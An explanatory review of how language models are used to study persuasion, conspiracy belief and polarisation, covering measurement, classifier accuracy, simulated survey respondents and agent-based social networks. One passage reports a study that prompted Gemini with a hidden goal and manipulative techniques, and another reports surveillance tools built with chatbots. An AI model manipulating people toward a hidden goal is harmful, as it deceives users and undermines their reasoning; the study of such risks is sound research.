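# Language models in research on opinion manipulation, conspiracy belief and polarisation, and the risk of misuse

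## What do manipulation, conspiracy thinking and polarisation mean, and how are they measured?

Large language models are the programs that produce the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists now use these models to study how people form political opinions and what changes them. Some researchers have a model search social media posts for propaganda. Others have it answer surveys in place of voters, or talk with people who believe a conspiracy theory or dislike the other party. This research is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. A model that can persuade people to give up a false belief may also be able to persuade them to adopt one, and a government, a campaign or an AI company could use that ability on millions of people.

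Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. They then shape how it responds through further training, called post-training, often on example answers and people's ratings of the model's replies. A company or research team that runs a chatbot on the model can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. Guardrails are the training and filters meant to stop the model from producing harmful output. The system prompt is especially useful for experiments on opinion, because a researcher can change a few lines of instruction, keep the model itself fixed and compare the results.

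### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, feels or does through communication. Both an accurate leaflet and a lie can persuade. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, also treats manipulation as a subset of persuasion. It contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, in which the persuader is open about the goal and the other person can weigh the evidence.

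Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most proposals into three kinds, which describe manipulation as bypassing reason, tricking its target, or applying pressure short of coercion. Each kind misses familiar cases. For example, many people would call nagging manipulative, though it is neither hidden nor deceptive. A definition in terms of deception and exploited weakness excludes some nagging, but that is acceptable when the persuader is a chatbot that a person can close at any moment.

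Selectively chosen true facts are harder to classify. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* compares an accurate news article about a healthy young person who died after a COVID-19 vaccination, which is rare, with a false post about microchips in the vaccine. It describes research by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand on which kind of content did more damage. They estimated how much 13,206 widely viewed Facebook links had reduced people's intention to get vaccinated. MIT Sloan reports their estimate that vaccine-sceptical content without a fact-checker's flag had 46 times the effect of flagged misinformation. That figure compares total effects, which depend on how many people saw each link as well as how persuasive it was, so it does not mean that one true article is 46 times as persuasive as one false post.

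Whether an article about a death after vaccination manipulates its readers depends on things outside its text. The article doesn't bypass their reason, since they can think about what they have read. But readers who learn of the death, and not of the number of people vaccinated safely, will probably overestimate the danger. Some accounts of manipulation as trickery cover this case, because they count misdirected attention as a fault that a manipulator can induce. A local reporter covering a death and a campaigner who circulates only reports of such deaths may publish the same text. They differ in intent and in what they leave out, and readers can't see either difference from the article alone.

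Experiments run into the same difficulty. Akbulut and colleagues compared people who talked with a model to a control group who read information cards that were also chosen to favour one side. Their comparison therefore measures what a conversation adds to one-sided information, but not the effect of that information by itself.

### Belief in one conspiracy theory and a conspiratorial outlook

A conspiracy theory is a claim that powerful people secretly plotted an event. *What Are Conspiracy Theories?* (Douglas and Sutton, 2023) defines it more fully as a claim that at least two people or groups secretly worked together towards some goal, and that what they did matters to the public, though few people know about it. A conspiracy theory can be true under this definition, and some are, though most of those that psychologists study have poor support.

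Some philosophers apply the term "conspiracy theory" to any account of a conspiracy, including well-established ones. *What Is a Conspiracy Theory?* reports that, on this neutral definition, the official finding that al-Qaeda plotted the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a conspiracy theory, and anyone who knows some history believes many conspiracy theories. Defenders of the definition welcome this result, while critics take it as proof that the definition is wrong. Researchers measuring "conspiracy belief" must therefore decide whether believing in a documented plot adds to a person's score.

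Some questionnaires measure belief in particular conspiracy theories, while others measure a general readiness to believe in plots. The Belief in Conspiracy Theories Inventory is of the first kind. It has 15 items, one of which concerns a secretive "New World Order" that plans to replace sovereign governments. Such items soon become outdated and work poorly across countries, since people in some countries may never have heard of the New World Order. Bruder, Haffke and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures*, therefore wrote the Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire, which asks about no particular event or theory. It has five items, including "I think that there are secret organizations that greatly influence political decisions". Respondents rate each from 0 (certainly not true) to 10 (certain).

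The general outlook is worth measuring because conspiracy beliefs tend to go together. Bruder and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who thought that Princess Diana had faked her own death were also more likely to think that someone had murdered her. But people can score high on some items without being very suspicious. Among respondents to the English version of their questionnaire, the statement that politicians usually hide their true motives averaged 8.1 out of 10, while the statement that government agencies closely monitor all citizens averaged 3.9. These respondents were volunteers who found the study online, partly through forums and social networks, so the averages do not describe any national population.

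Douglas and Sutton complain that researchers often choose between specific and general scales arbitrarily, and that some items fail to describe a conspiracy at all. One item is that the coronavirus is a scaremongering tactic to prevent Brexit, with no mention of who is doing the scaremongering. They also point out that firm believers are hard to recruit, so theories about entrenched belief rest largely on data from people with mild sympathies.

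Participants can instead name the theory themselves. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had each participant describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A language model condensed the description into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). This captures what a person believes, but every participant rates a different statement.

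### Two kinds of polarisation

Ideological polarisation is the distance between groups in their views on policy. The American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, measures these views on seven-point scales. On one scale in its 2024 questionnaire, available from the election-research project CSES (2025), 1 means the government should provide many fewer services to reduce spending, and 7 means it should provide many more even if spending rises. If Democrats averaged 5.5 and Republicans 3, the gap would be 2.5 points. Some measures also account for how tightly each group's views cluster, because parties whose averages are the same distance apart may overlap a great deal or hardly at all.

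Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side. Researchers usually measure it with the feeling thermometer, on which respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES) rate each party from 0 (coldest) to 100 degrees (warmest), with 50 as neutral. They typically subtract the rating of the other party from the rating of the respondent's own, so someone who gives their own party 75 and the other 25 scores 50. *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization* (Tyler and Iyengar, 2023) reports that this gap rose from 24 degrees in 1980 to 51 in 2020. Nearly all of the rise came from colder ratings of the opposing party. The share of partisans who rated that party 0 went from 8% in 2000 to 40% in 2020.

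Part of the recorded increase comes from a change in method. ANES moved from face-to-face interviews towards online questionnaires, and people are franker when no interviewer is present. Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) puts the difference at roughly 6 to 8 degrees. But the decline is real, since the average rating of the other party also fell in live interviews alone, from 48 in 1978 to 26 in 2024.

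A cold thermometer rating is not evidence of hatred, and it may not be about ordinary voters. Good Authority notes that people who rate "the Republican Party" seem to think mainly of its leaders and activists. *Measuring affective polarization* (2026), a review in *Political Psychology*, warns that seemingly harmless measurement choices like this can change results substantially. *A New Measure of Affective Polarization* (Campos and Federico, 2025) offers, in place of the single thermometer, nine questions about seeing opponents as alien, feeling aversion to them and regarding them as immoral. A conversation that raises a thermometer rating by five degrees may leave some of those attitudes unchanged.

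### How an experiment isolates an effect

Suppose people who discuss immigration with a chatbot hold milder views afterwards than people who do not. The chatbot may have changed their minds, or people with mild views may enjoy such discussions more. A randomised experiment rules out the second explanation by choosing at random who has the conversation. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average in age, party, temperament and every other trait, including those nobody measured. Any later difference larger than chance would produce is the effect of the conversation.

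The effect is always measured relative to what the control group did. Costello and colleagues had their control group talk with the same model about a neutral topic, which separates the effect of the arguments from the effect of chatting with the model. Most studies of AI persuasion are survey experiments, in which recruited participants read or discuss what the researcher assigns and then answer questions. A field experiment takes place in conditions close to everyday life, where people can ignore the message.

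Researchers report effects in several units, and an invented example shows how they relate. Ten people in a control group rate their agreement with a policy at 20, 25, 35, 35, 45, 55, 65, 65, 75 and 80. Ten others first talk with a chatbot that argues for the policy, and each then gives a rating 6 points higher than that of a counterpart in the control group. The standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average, is 20 in both groups.

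| Measure | Control | Chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement, 0 to 100 | 50 | 56 | 6 scale points |
| Share of people above 50 | 50% | 60% | 10 percentage points |
| Difference in averages divided by the SD | – | – | 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3 SD |

All three figures describe the same data. Many papers also call a point on a 0 to 100 agreement scale a percentage point, so a reader has to check whether "6 percentage points" refers to average agreement or to a share of people. Standard deviations allow comparison between a seven-point scale and a thermometer, but they depend on who took part. If participants already agree with one another, the SD might be 12, and the same 6 points would be 0.5 SD.

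None of these units shows whose opinions changed. If nine people had kept the control group's scores and the tenth had gone from 20 to 80, the average would still rise by 6 points and the share above the midpoint by 10 percentage points. Ten people per group would also be too few to trust the result. The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects compatible with the data, would run from about −12 to +24 points. With 1,000 people in each group, it would run from about +4 to +8 points. A true effect of that size would be large compared with that of ordinary campaigning, which usually changes opinion very little.

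### What language models do in this research

A model used as a classifier assigns a label to a text, such as "propaganda" or "not propaganda". Costello and colleagues used their model this way to decide whether what a participant described was a conspiracy theory. Labelling errors affect a study's results because the labels determine which people or posts the researchers count.

A simulated respondent is a language model prompted to answer as a person with given characteristics would, such as a retired Republican teacher in Ohio. Researchers can ask it a thousand questions in an afternoon, at little cost and without exposing anyone to a manipulative message. But Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind, so a test on simulated users is informative only to the extent that they respond as real people would.

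Conversation partner is the newest of the four roles, and it was hardly practicable on a large scale before language models. Believers in the same conspiracy theory often rely on different evidence, and many know their subject better than the sceptics who argue with them. Costello and colleagues reasoned that a standard leaflet or video fails because it does not address the particular evidence each person finds convincing. A human expert could address it, but their study involved 2,190 believers in conversations that averaged 8.4 minutes, or about 300 hours in total. Human partners would have had to be ready for any theory a participant brought up and follow the same instructions every time. Older chatbots worked from scripts and could not respond to arguments their designers had not foreseen. A language model can answer each person's own reasons, and researchers can run many such conversations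 at once and keep a full transcript of each.

Finally, researchers can test the risks posed by the model itself. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. One system prompt gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use specific manipulative techniques. Another gave it a hidden goal but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. The team counted how often the model used manipulative techniques, and separately measured whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. The counts did not consistently predict the changes, so how often a model uses manipulative techniques is not a reliable measure of whether it influenced people.

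## How well do language models detect propaganda, conspiracy claims and partisan hostility in text?

*How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) traces political scientists' use of automated text analysis back to Wordscores, a 2003 method that placed party documents on a scale by comparing their word frequencies with those of texts with known positions. Language models made this work much easier because researchers can describe a category in plain English. Gilardi and colleagues reported in 2023 that a model could match or beat human annotators on some tasks, and many other papers followed. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on labelling text with language models and found that 85 recommended it, but more than half of those 85 did not address how to validate the labels.

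### From codebook to labelled collection

The work starts with a codebook, a written definition of each category with rules for borderline cases. In *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions* (2026), for example, coders marked a tweet as "no" if it contained misinformation but did not explicitly endorse the conspiracy theory. Small choices in the codebook matter a lot. The instructions in *Conspiracy Frame* (2026) are to look for a harmful plan or signs of secrecy, and their worked example labels a US Justice Department announcement about a Russian influence operation "conspiratorial". That label is defensible under the neutral definition of a conspiracy theory, but a researcher interested in unfounded claims would call it an error. A better model would not fix this error, because it comes from the instructions.

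Next, at least two people label the same sample independently. Raw agreement can mislead because two coders who each flagged a random 2% of posts would still agree on about 96% of them. Researchers therefore report a statistic such as kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If coders agree on 80% of posts and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is (80 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 0.6. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

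The researcher then either prompts a model with the codebook or fine-tunes one, which means training it further on labelled examples. They test the model on human-labelled posts that were not used in training or in writing the prompt. Precision is the share of posts flagged by the model that people also flagged. Recall is the share of posts flagged by people that the model also flagged. F1 combines the two in a number between 0 and 1 that is high only when both are high. Macro-F1 averages the F1 of each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

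*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a model to classify chatbot users' messages as political or not, and human coders checked 3,000 of them. Precision was 0.77 and recall 0.92. The model flagged 1,543 messages as political and the coders flagged 1,287, so counting the model's labels would overstate the number of political messages by 20%, even though it agreed with the coders on 85% of the sample. It makes sense to label the full collection only after a check like this.

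### Propaganda techniques

Most studies of propaganda look for rhetorical techniques such as name-calling, appeals to fear and "bandwagon" claims that everyone already agrees. A standard dataset comes from the 2020 round of SemEval, a series of contests in which research teams test their systems on shared data. It has 536 news articles in which trained annotators marked 8,981 instances of propaganda.

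*Unmasking Propaganda* (Creanga, Lihor and Dinu, 2026) tested 17 models on whole articles, asking which of 14 techniques each article contained. The best, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, reached an F1 of 0.64, with recall of 0.78 and precision of 0.54, so nearly half of the techniques it reported were not in the annotations. DeBERTa, a much smaller fine-tuned model, scored 0.63. Gemini scored 0.94 on emotionally loaded language, the most common technique, and 0.18 on bandwagon appeals. Its average across the 14 techniques was 0.52. The paper presents its results as an improvement on the best 2020 score of 0.62, but the 2020 contestants had a different task, which was to name the technique in a passage the organisers gave them.

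Finding the exact phrase that uses a propaganda technique is much harder. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (Jose and Greenstadt, 2025) tested three models from 2024 or earlier on this task for six techniques, and the best, GPT-4, scored 0.16. Jose and Greenstadt compare this with 0.67 for a fine-tuned system from the 2020 contest, but that system was probably given the passages. The human labels are also uncertain. Agreement between annotators of the underlying articles was only 0.24 to 0.28 before they discussed their differences, and Jose and Greenstadt suspect that some of the models' "false" detections are real instances that people missed.

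*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a working tool that highlights persuasion techniques on web pages. Its classifier has a macro-F1 of 0.24 across 23 techniques and nine languages. With a score that low, a highlight is a reason to reread the sentence, and counts of individual techniques would be nearly worthless.

### Conspiracy claims, endorsed or only mentioned

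A post that reports on a conspiracy theory, mocks it or argues against it uses much the same words as a post that endorses it. SemEval's 2026 conspiracy task tested whether systems could tell these apart, using about 4,100 statements that Reddit users had written to accompany links. *UCSC NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 10* (Marhoefer, Suvakovic and colleagues, 2026) includes two of them. In one, a user says, citing a report, that Germany upset other EU states by securing a disproportionate share of vaccines. In the other, a user insists that Jeffrey Epstein's death was not suicide. Both statements contain an actor, a victim and some evidence, but the annotators counted only the second as conspiratorial.

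Spanakis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 10*, call the resulting error the "Reporter Trap". When they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a single plain prompt, it scored a macro-F1 of 0.53 on 100 development posts, about the same as coin-flipping. They then built a more elaborate system on the same model. For each post, they used separate prompts to have the model argue that the post endorsed a conspiracy theory, argue that it did not, examine its literal meaning and examine its stance. They used a final prompt to have it weigh the four verdicts. They also gave the system examples of posts that used conspiracy vocabulary without endorsing anything. It scored 0.79 on the same 100 posts and 0.75 on the 938-post test set, but it used almost eight times as much text per post and still misclassified ironic posts.

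Fine-tuning did as well with far fewer resources. In *mdok-style at SemEval-2026 Task 10*, Macko (2026) reports test-set scores of 0.75 for a DeBERTa model with under half a billion parameters and 0.78 for a model more than sixty times as large. The best of the 52 entries in the contest's unofficial ranking scored 0.89, and most scored between 0.71 and 0.80.

These scores somewhat overstate how well the systems would do on real collections, which include unclear posts. Annotators had marked 18% of the posts "can't tell", and the organisers left those out of the scoring. Marhoefer and colleagues' classifier scored 0.67 when it had to handle all three labels and 0.77 on the official test, a rise they attribute partly to the exclusion. Small test sets can also produce inflated scores. In *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media* (2026), GPT-4o-mini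 scored 0.90, but on only 150 posts, and the researchers had picked it from a dozen models because it did best on those same posts.

### Hostility and political position

The largest recent test of hostility detection is another SemEval contest, which Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues (2026) ran on more than 110,000 texts in 22 languages and reported in *SemEval-2026 Task 9*. The first task was to detect whether a text was polarised, meaning that it expressed sharp division or antagonism between groups. The best English system scored 0.83 on this task, but scores fell to 0.53 for identifying the kind of group division, such as political or religious, and 0.51 for identifying the form of hostility, such as vilification or dehumanisation. Performance also varied sharply between languages, with participating systems finding on average 91% of religiously polarised texts in Hindi and 37% in Telugu.

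Agreement between human annotators was also modest, with a kappa of 0.39 in English and 0.13 in Burmese. The best Burmese system still scored 0.89, which shows that a system can reproduce a dataset's final labels very well even when the annotators barely agreed. The labels describe the wording of a text, not how warmly or coldly its writer feels towards the other party. Models that score hostility can also be used to rank posts in a social media feed.

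Political position is a matter of degree, so researchers often avoid asking a model for one overall verdict. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* follows a method Le Mens and Gallego published in 2025, in which a model answers narrow questions about single sentences and the researcher averages the answers. Averaging cancels out random mistakes but does not remove a bias that affects all the answers.

Baumann and colleagues tested whether such labels support the conclusions researchers want to draw from them. They took 37 labelling tasks from published studies and had 18 models produce 13 million labels. Then they ran each statistical comparison twice, once with human labels and once with the model's. In one comparison, they tested whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For the most capable models, the two sets of labels led to different conclusions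 about 31% of the time. The rate was about 5% for detecting humour and above 65% for classifying ideology with some models. The newest models in the study were of GPT-4o's generation, so the rates may be lower for current ones.

### Why a good classifier can overcount

Suppose 2% of 10,000 posts contain a conspiracy claim. A classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
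|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a conspiracy claim | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Does not | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 670 posts, of which 180 are conspiratorial, so its precision is 27%. A researcher who reported the flagged share would say that 6.7% of posts are conspiratorial, when the true figure is 2%. Because conspiratorial posts are so rare, even a low error rate on ordinary posts produces many false alarms. In the SemEval training data, where 43% of posts are conspiratorial, the same classifier would have a precision of 93%. Precision measured on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to precision on a typical social media feed.

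If the error rates are known, the true share can be recovered. The flagged share equals recall times the true share, plus the false-alarm rate times the remainder. Rearranged:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate) = (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate. Assuming a rate of 4% would give an estimate of 3.1%, and assuming 6% would give 0.8%. Measuring a 5% false-alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 posts that people have labelled as containing no conspiracy claim.

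### Bias, wording and models that change

The formula also assumes that the error rates are the same for everyone. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary posts by Democrats and 8% of those by Republicans, it would flag 6.7% of all Democrats' posts and 9.6% of all Republicans' posts, even if 2% of each group's posts were conspiratorial. There is reason to expect such differences. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) builds on a finding that human coders judge a political statement partly by the party named in it, and argues that models will do the same because party names carry so much information about a text. Researchers can remove the names before labelling, but style and topic may still reveal the party. Measuring error rates separately for each group is a more direct check.

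Results also depend on how the prompt is worded. When Creanga and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to explain each propaganda technique it reported, recall rose from 0.71 to 0.95 but precision fell from 0.54 to 0.37. A researcher can exploit such differences by trying several prompts and models and reporting only the results they prefer. Baumann and colleagues found that for 94% of comparisons with no real difference between groups, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Careful prompt-writing offered little protection, since the choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in errors. They recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

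Companies also update and retire their models, after which nobody can reproduce the labels exactly. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) proposes running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, alongside the closed one. If the two perform indistinguishably, researchers can still replicate the result with the open model after the closed one is gone. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) ran a similar check in its study of politicians in 26 countries. Three of its four main findings held with an open classifier, including the rise in incivility over time, though the estimated rise was smaller. The paper attributes the weaker results to the open model's lower precision.

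### Correcting the labels with a human-coded sample

Prediction-powered inference lets researchers use model labels without assuming they are accurate. People label a random sample, and the researcher measures the error in the model's average for that sample and subtracts it from the model's average for the full collection. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that this removes the bias because the model's two averages estimate the same quantity, so they cancel out and leave an estimate based on the human labels.

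In the example above, people might label 1,000 of the 10,000 posts and find 20 conspiracy claims where the classifier flags 67. The classifier therefore overcounts by 4.7 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 6.7 − 4.7 = 2%, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way. The 1,000 human labels alone would have given the same estimate with a margin of about 0.8, so using the classifier made the estimate less precise. Later versions of the method weight the model's labels according to their accuracy. The weight here is about a quarter, which reduces the margin to roughly 0.7. The gain is small because the classifier's false alarms far outnumber the real conspiracy claims. More accurate models help more, and *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that using a model's probabilities for each label, instead of only its top choice, can also affect the gain.

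Baumann and colleagues reached a similar view after testing 21 ways of combining human and model labels. With 100 human labels and no model labels, false findings occurred about 10% of the time, compared with 30 to 40% when researchers added uncorrected model labels. Statistical corrections reduced false findings to the expected level but raised, by up to 60 percentage points, the share of real effects that were missed. A modest human-coded sample is often safer evidence for a claim that something new exists.

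### Surveillance and censorship

A censor can use the same procedure with a different codebook. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked dataset of 133,000 pieces of content, with prompts that tell models how to classify and rank sensitive material in 38 categories. The dataset's exact origin is unclear.

Errors also matter more when the aim is to find individuals. A researcher can correct a total for false alarms but still cannot identify which 490 of the 670 posts were wrongly flagged. An authority that acted on the flags would mostly pursue the wrong people. Spanakis and colleagues acknowledge the dual-use risk of their conspiracy detector and recommend human oversight of any deployment.

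OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) reports that the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that were writing sales pitches and fixing code for a social media monitoring tool. The tool ran on other companies' models. The operators claimed to have used it to send Chinese security services real-time reports about protests in the West, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Finds Evidence AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT*. OpenAI later banned a user who wanted help planning a "probe" to scan platforms including X, Facebook and TikTok for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. The company could not verify whether any Chinese government body had used the probe.

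## Can simulated people stand in for real ones in studies of polarisation?

Researchers also use language models to generate data, not just to label what real people wrote. They do this because real participants are expensive and social media companies rarely let outsiders change a platform and measure the result. Some researchers have a model answer surveys in place of people. Others put many simulated users, each controlled by a model, on an artificial social network and watch what they do.

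### Answering a survey as someone else

Researchers build a simulated sample by prompting a model with the traits of each participant in a real survey, such as age, race, education and party, and compare the model's answers with the participants' answers.

Argyle and colleagues popularised the method in 2023, showing that prompts built from demographic traits could reproduce overall patterns in US political surveys (*When Synthetic Users Fail*, 2026). *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) summarises a 2024 objection from Bisbee and colleagues that simulated answers can have the right average but vary too little, and can give different estimates from real answers of how opinions depend on traits such as age or party.

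Newer models still understate how much people disagree. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared a model's predictions with people's answers to 22 new questions. The model ranked the questions by average answer fairly well (a correlation of 0.71 with the actual order), and its typical error was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was much worse at predicting which questions people would disagree about, with a correlation of 0.31, which fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Its simulated respondents also agreed with one another more than real people did. Further training on an earlier wave of the survey improved the ranking, but the model still understated disagreement.

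Some researchers build "digital twins", simulated versions of particular individuals. In the Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) finds that surveys of these twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. In a companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) adds that the twins exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

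An earlier project had more success with agents modelled on 1,052 Americans. The agents reproduced people's answers nearly as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again two weeks later, a result that *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* cites in favour of synthetic data. The amount of detail in the profile probably matters. *Simulating Public Opinion* argues that demographic traits alone often give too little information about a person, and adds attitudes and moral values to its profiles.

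Elections are a useful test of simulated respondents because nobody can fit a model to the results in advance. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* found that synthetic polls in 14 US Senate races typically missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in that result. Its earlier *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found that switching to GPT-5 and adding information about respondents did not reliably improve accuracy. One estimate of immigration attitudes was off by 11.3 percentage points.

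### Why missing disagreement distorts polarisation

Too little variance is a minor problem in most surveys but a serious one in a study of polarisation. In this invented example, a model predicts each party's average support for a policy exactly, and its only error is to understate the disagreement within each party. The parties are the same size, and each party's answers follow a bell curve.

| | People | Simulated respondents |
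|---|---|---|
| Democrats' average, 0 to 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Republicans' average | 40 | 40 |
| Standard deviation within each party | 20 | 8 |
| Gap between the parties, in standard deviations | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Republicans more supportive than the average Democrat | 16% | 0.6% |
| Share of all variance explained by party | 20% | 61% |

The last row comes from adding the variance between parties to the variance within them. Each party's average is 10 points from the overall average of 50, so the variance between parties is 10² = 100 in both columns. The variance within parties is 20² = 400 for people and 8² = 64 for the model. Party therefore explains 100 ÷ 500, or 20%, of the variance among real people and 100 ÷ 164, or about 61%, among simulated ones. A researcher who checked only the averages would miss that the simulated parties overlap much less than the real ones.

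Experiments inherit the distortion, because the same 3-point effect would be 0.15 standard deviations among the people and 0.38 among the simulated respondents.

Polarisation also depends on whether someone's view on one issue, such as taxes, predicts their view on another, such as immigration. Models reproduce these connections poorly. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews work in which neither persona prompts nor further training recovered the correlations between answers in the World Values Survey, an international opinion study. In other work it cites, models answered too consistently. It also mentions a conventional statistical method that matched the best simulated respondents without using a language model.

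### A social network with no people on it

In an agent-based model, a researcher programs many simulated individuals, lets them interact and observes what emerges. Traditional versions use simple rules, such as "move closer to the opinions of your neighbours". In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) replaced these rules with a language model, mainly GPT-4o-mini, and used the resulting network to test six proposals for making social media less divisive.

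Larooij and Törnberg based 500 simulated users on respondents to the American National Election Studies, giving each user a respondent's age, income, religion, party and other traits. A language model then invented an occupation and hobbies for each. At every step, the program picked a user at random and prompted the model with that user's biography. The model could then write a post about one of ten news headlines, repost something or follow someone. Each user saw five posts from accounts they followed and five popular posts from accounts they did not. A run lasted 10,000 steps, and the researchers ran each version of the network five times.

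The users sorted themselves by party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E–I index, which subtracts same-party connections from cross-party ones and divides by the total. It averaged −0.84, meaning about 92% of connections were within a party. The top 10% of users held 75 to 80% of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower numbers. In one of the five runs, the correlation was practically zero.

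Larooij and Törnberg then made each change in a more extreme form than a real platform would accept.

| Change | Followers of the most-followed user | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | – |
| Show the newest posts instead of popular ones | 56 | Partisan users' advantage grew; users still followed their own party |
| Show heavily reposted content less | 132 | No measurable effect on party sorting or partisan users' advantage |
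| Show more posts from political opponents | 188 | Little effect on any outcome |
| Favour empathetic and well-reasoned posts | 168 | Same-party connections fell to about 87%; partisan users' advantage shrank; attention became slightly more unequal overall |
| Hide repost and follower counts | 190 | Users followed and reposted somewhat more |
| Hide biographies | 192 | Little effect |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that echo chambers and unequal attention can arise without recommendation algorithms, because people repost what provokes them and reposts determine whom others discover and follow. But their basic network used a simple algorithm to fill half of each feed with popular posts from strangers. The version that showed the newest posts is better evidence for their claim, because it removed the ranking by popularity and users still sorted themselves by party.

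### Polarisation that comes from the prompt

The simulation can inform us about real platforms only if a model told to be a Republican reacts to posts roughly as Republicans do. Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*. They asked six small open-weight models how likely they were to endorse each of 7,730 tweets about the war in Ukraine, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). Half of the tweets used a persuasion technique such as name-calling. The prompt told the model to be a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user.

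The left-leaning and right-leaning personas gave almost the same average ratings to tweets without a persuasion technique, 3.36 and 3.43. For tweets with one, the averages were 2.41 and 3.43, so the partisan gap grew from 0.08 to 1.02 points. In a second test on 3,532 passages from news articles, the gap grew from 0.24 to 0.51. With no party in the prompt, the models gave persuasive tweets low ratings, about 2.1.

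Antelmi and colleagues did not ask people to rate the same messages, so they cannot tell whether the personas exaggerate partisan differences or whether real partisans might differ just as much. The persuasive tweets may also have taken different positions on the war from the other tweets, so the personas could have been responding to the position rather than the technique. The experiment does show that changing one word in the prompt can create a partisan divide.

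A simulated network may seem to reproduce polarisation only because the model exaggerates the political identities that the designer gives the agents. When shown provocative posts, such agents will repost and follow along party lines under almost any platform rules. The network will look realistically divided, and every proposed remedy will look weak, which is roughly what Larooij and Törnberg found. They obtained the same broad patterns with two other models, so a quirk of GPT-4o-mini probably doesn't explain the result. But models trained on similar text could share the same stereotypes of partisans.

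### What would count as validation

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists ways researchers have checked their simulations. Some compare averages and standard deviations with those of a real survey, some compare subgroups, and some test whether simulated and real treatment effects correlate. Predicting answers that nobody has yet collected is stronger evidence than matching a published survey, whose results may have been in the model's training data. The simulation should also reproduce the disagreement within groups and the connections between opinions, and it should predict more accurately than a simpler alternative such as last year's poll or an ordinary statistical model.

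If a simulated network produces echo chambers, that is only weak evidence that its simulated people behave like real ones, since many different mechanisms could produce echo chambers. A better test is whether the simulation can predict the effect of a change to the network. Academics working with platforms have already tested such changes by showing real users chronological feeds, or fewer posts from like-minded sources. A simulation would deserve some trust if it forecast the size of these effects before its designers knew them, and did so with several models and differently worded personas. Larooij and Törnberg do not claim to have met that standard. They describe their findings as a starting point for further inquiry and acknowledge that generative simulations are even harder to calibrate than traditional ones.

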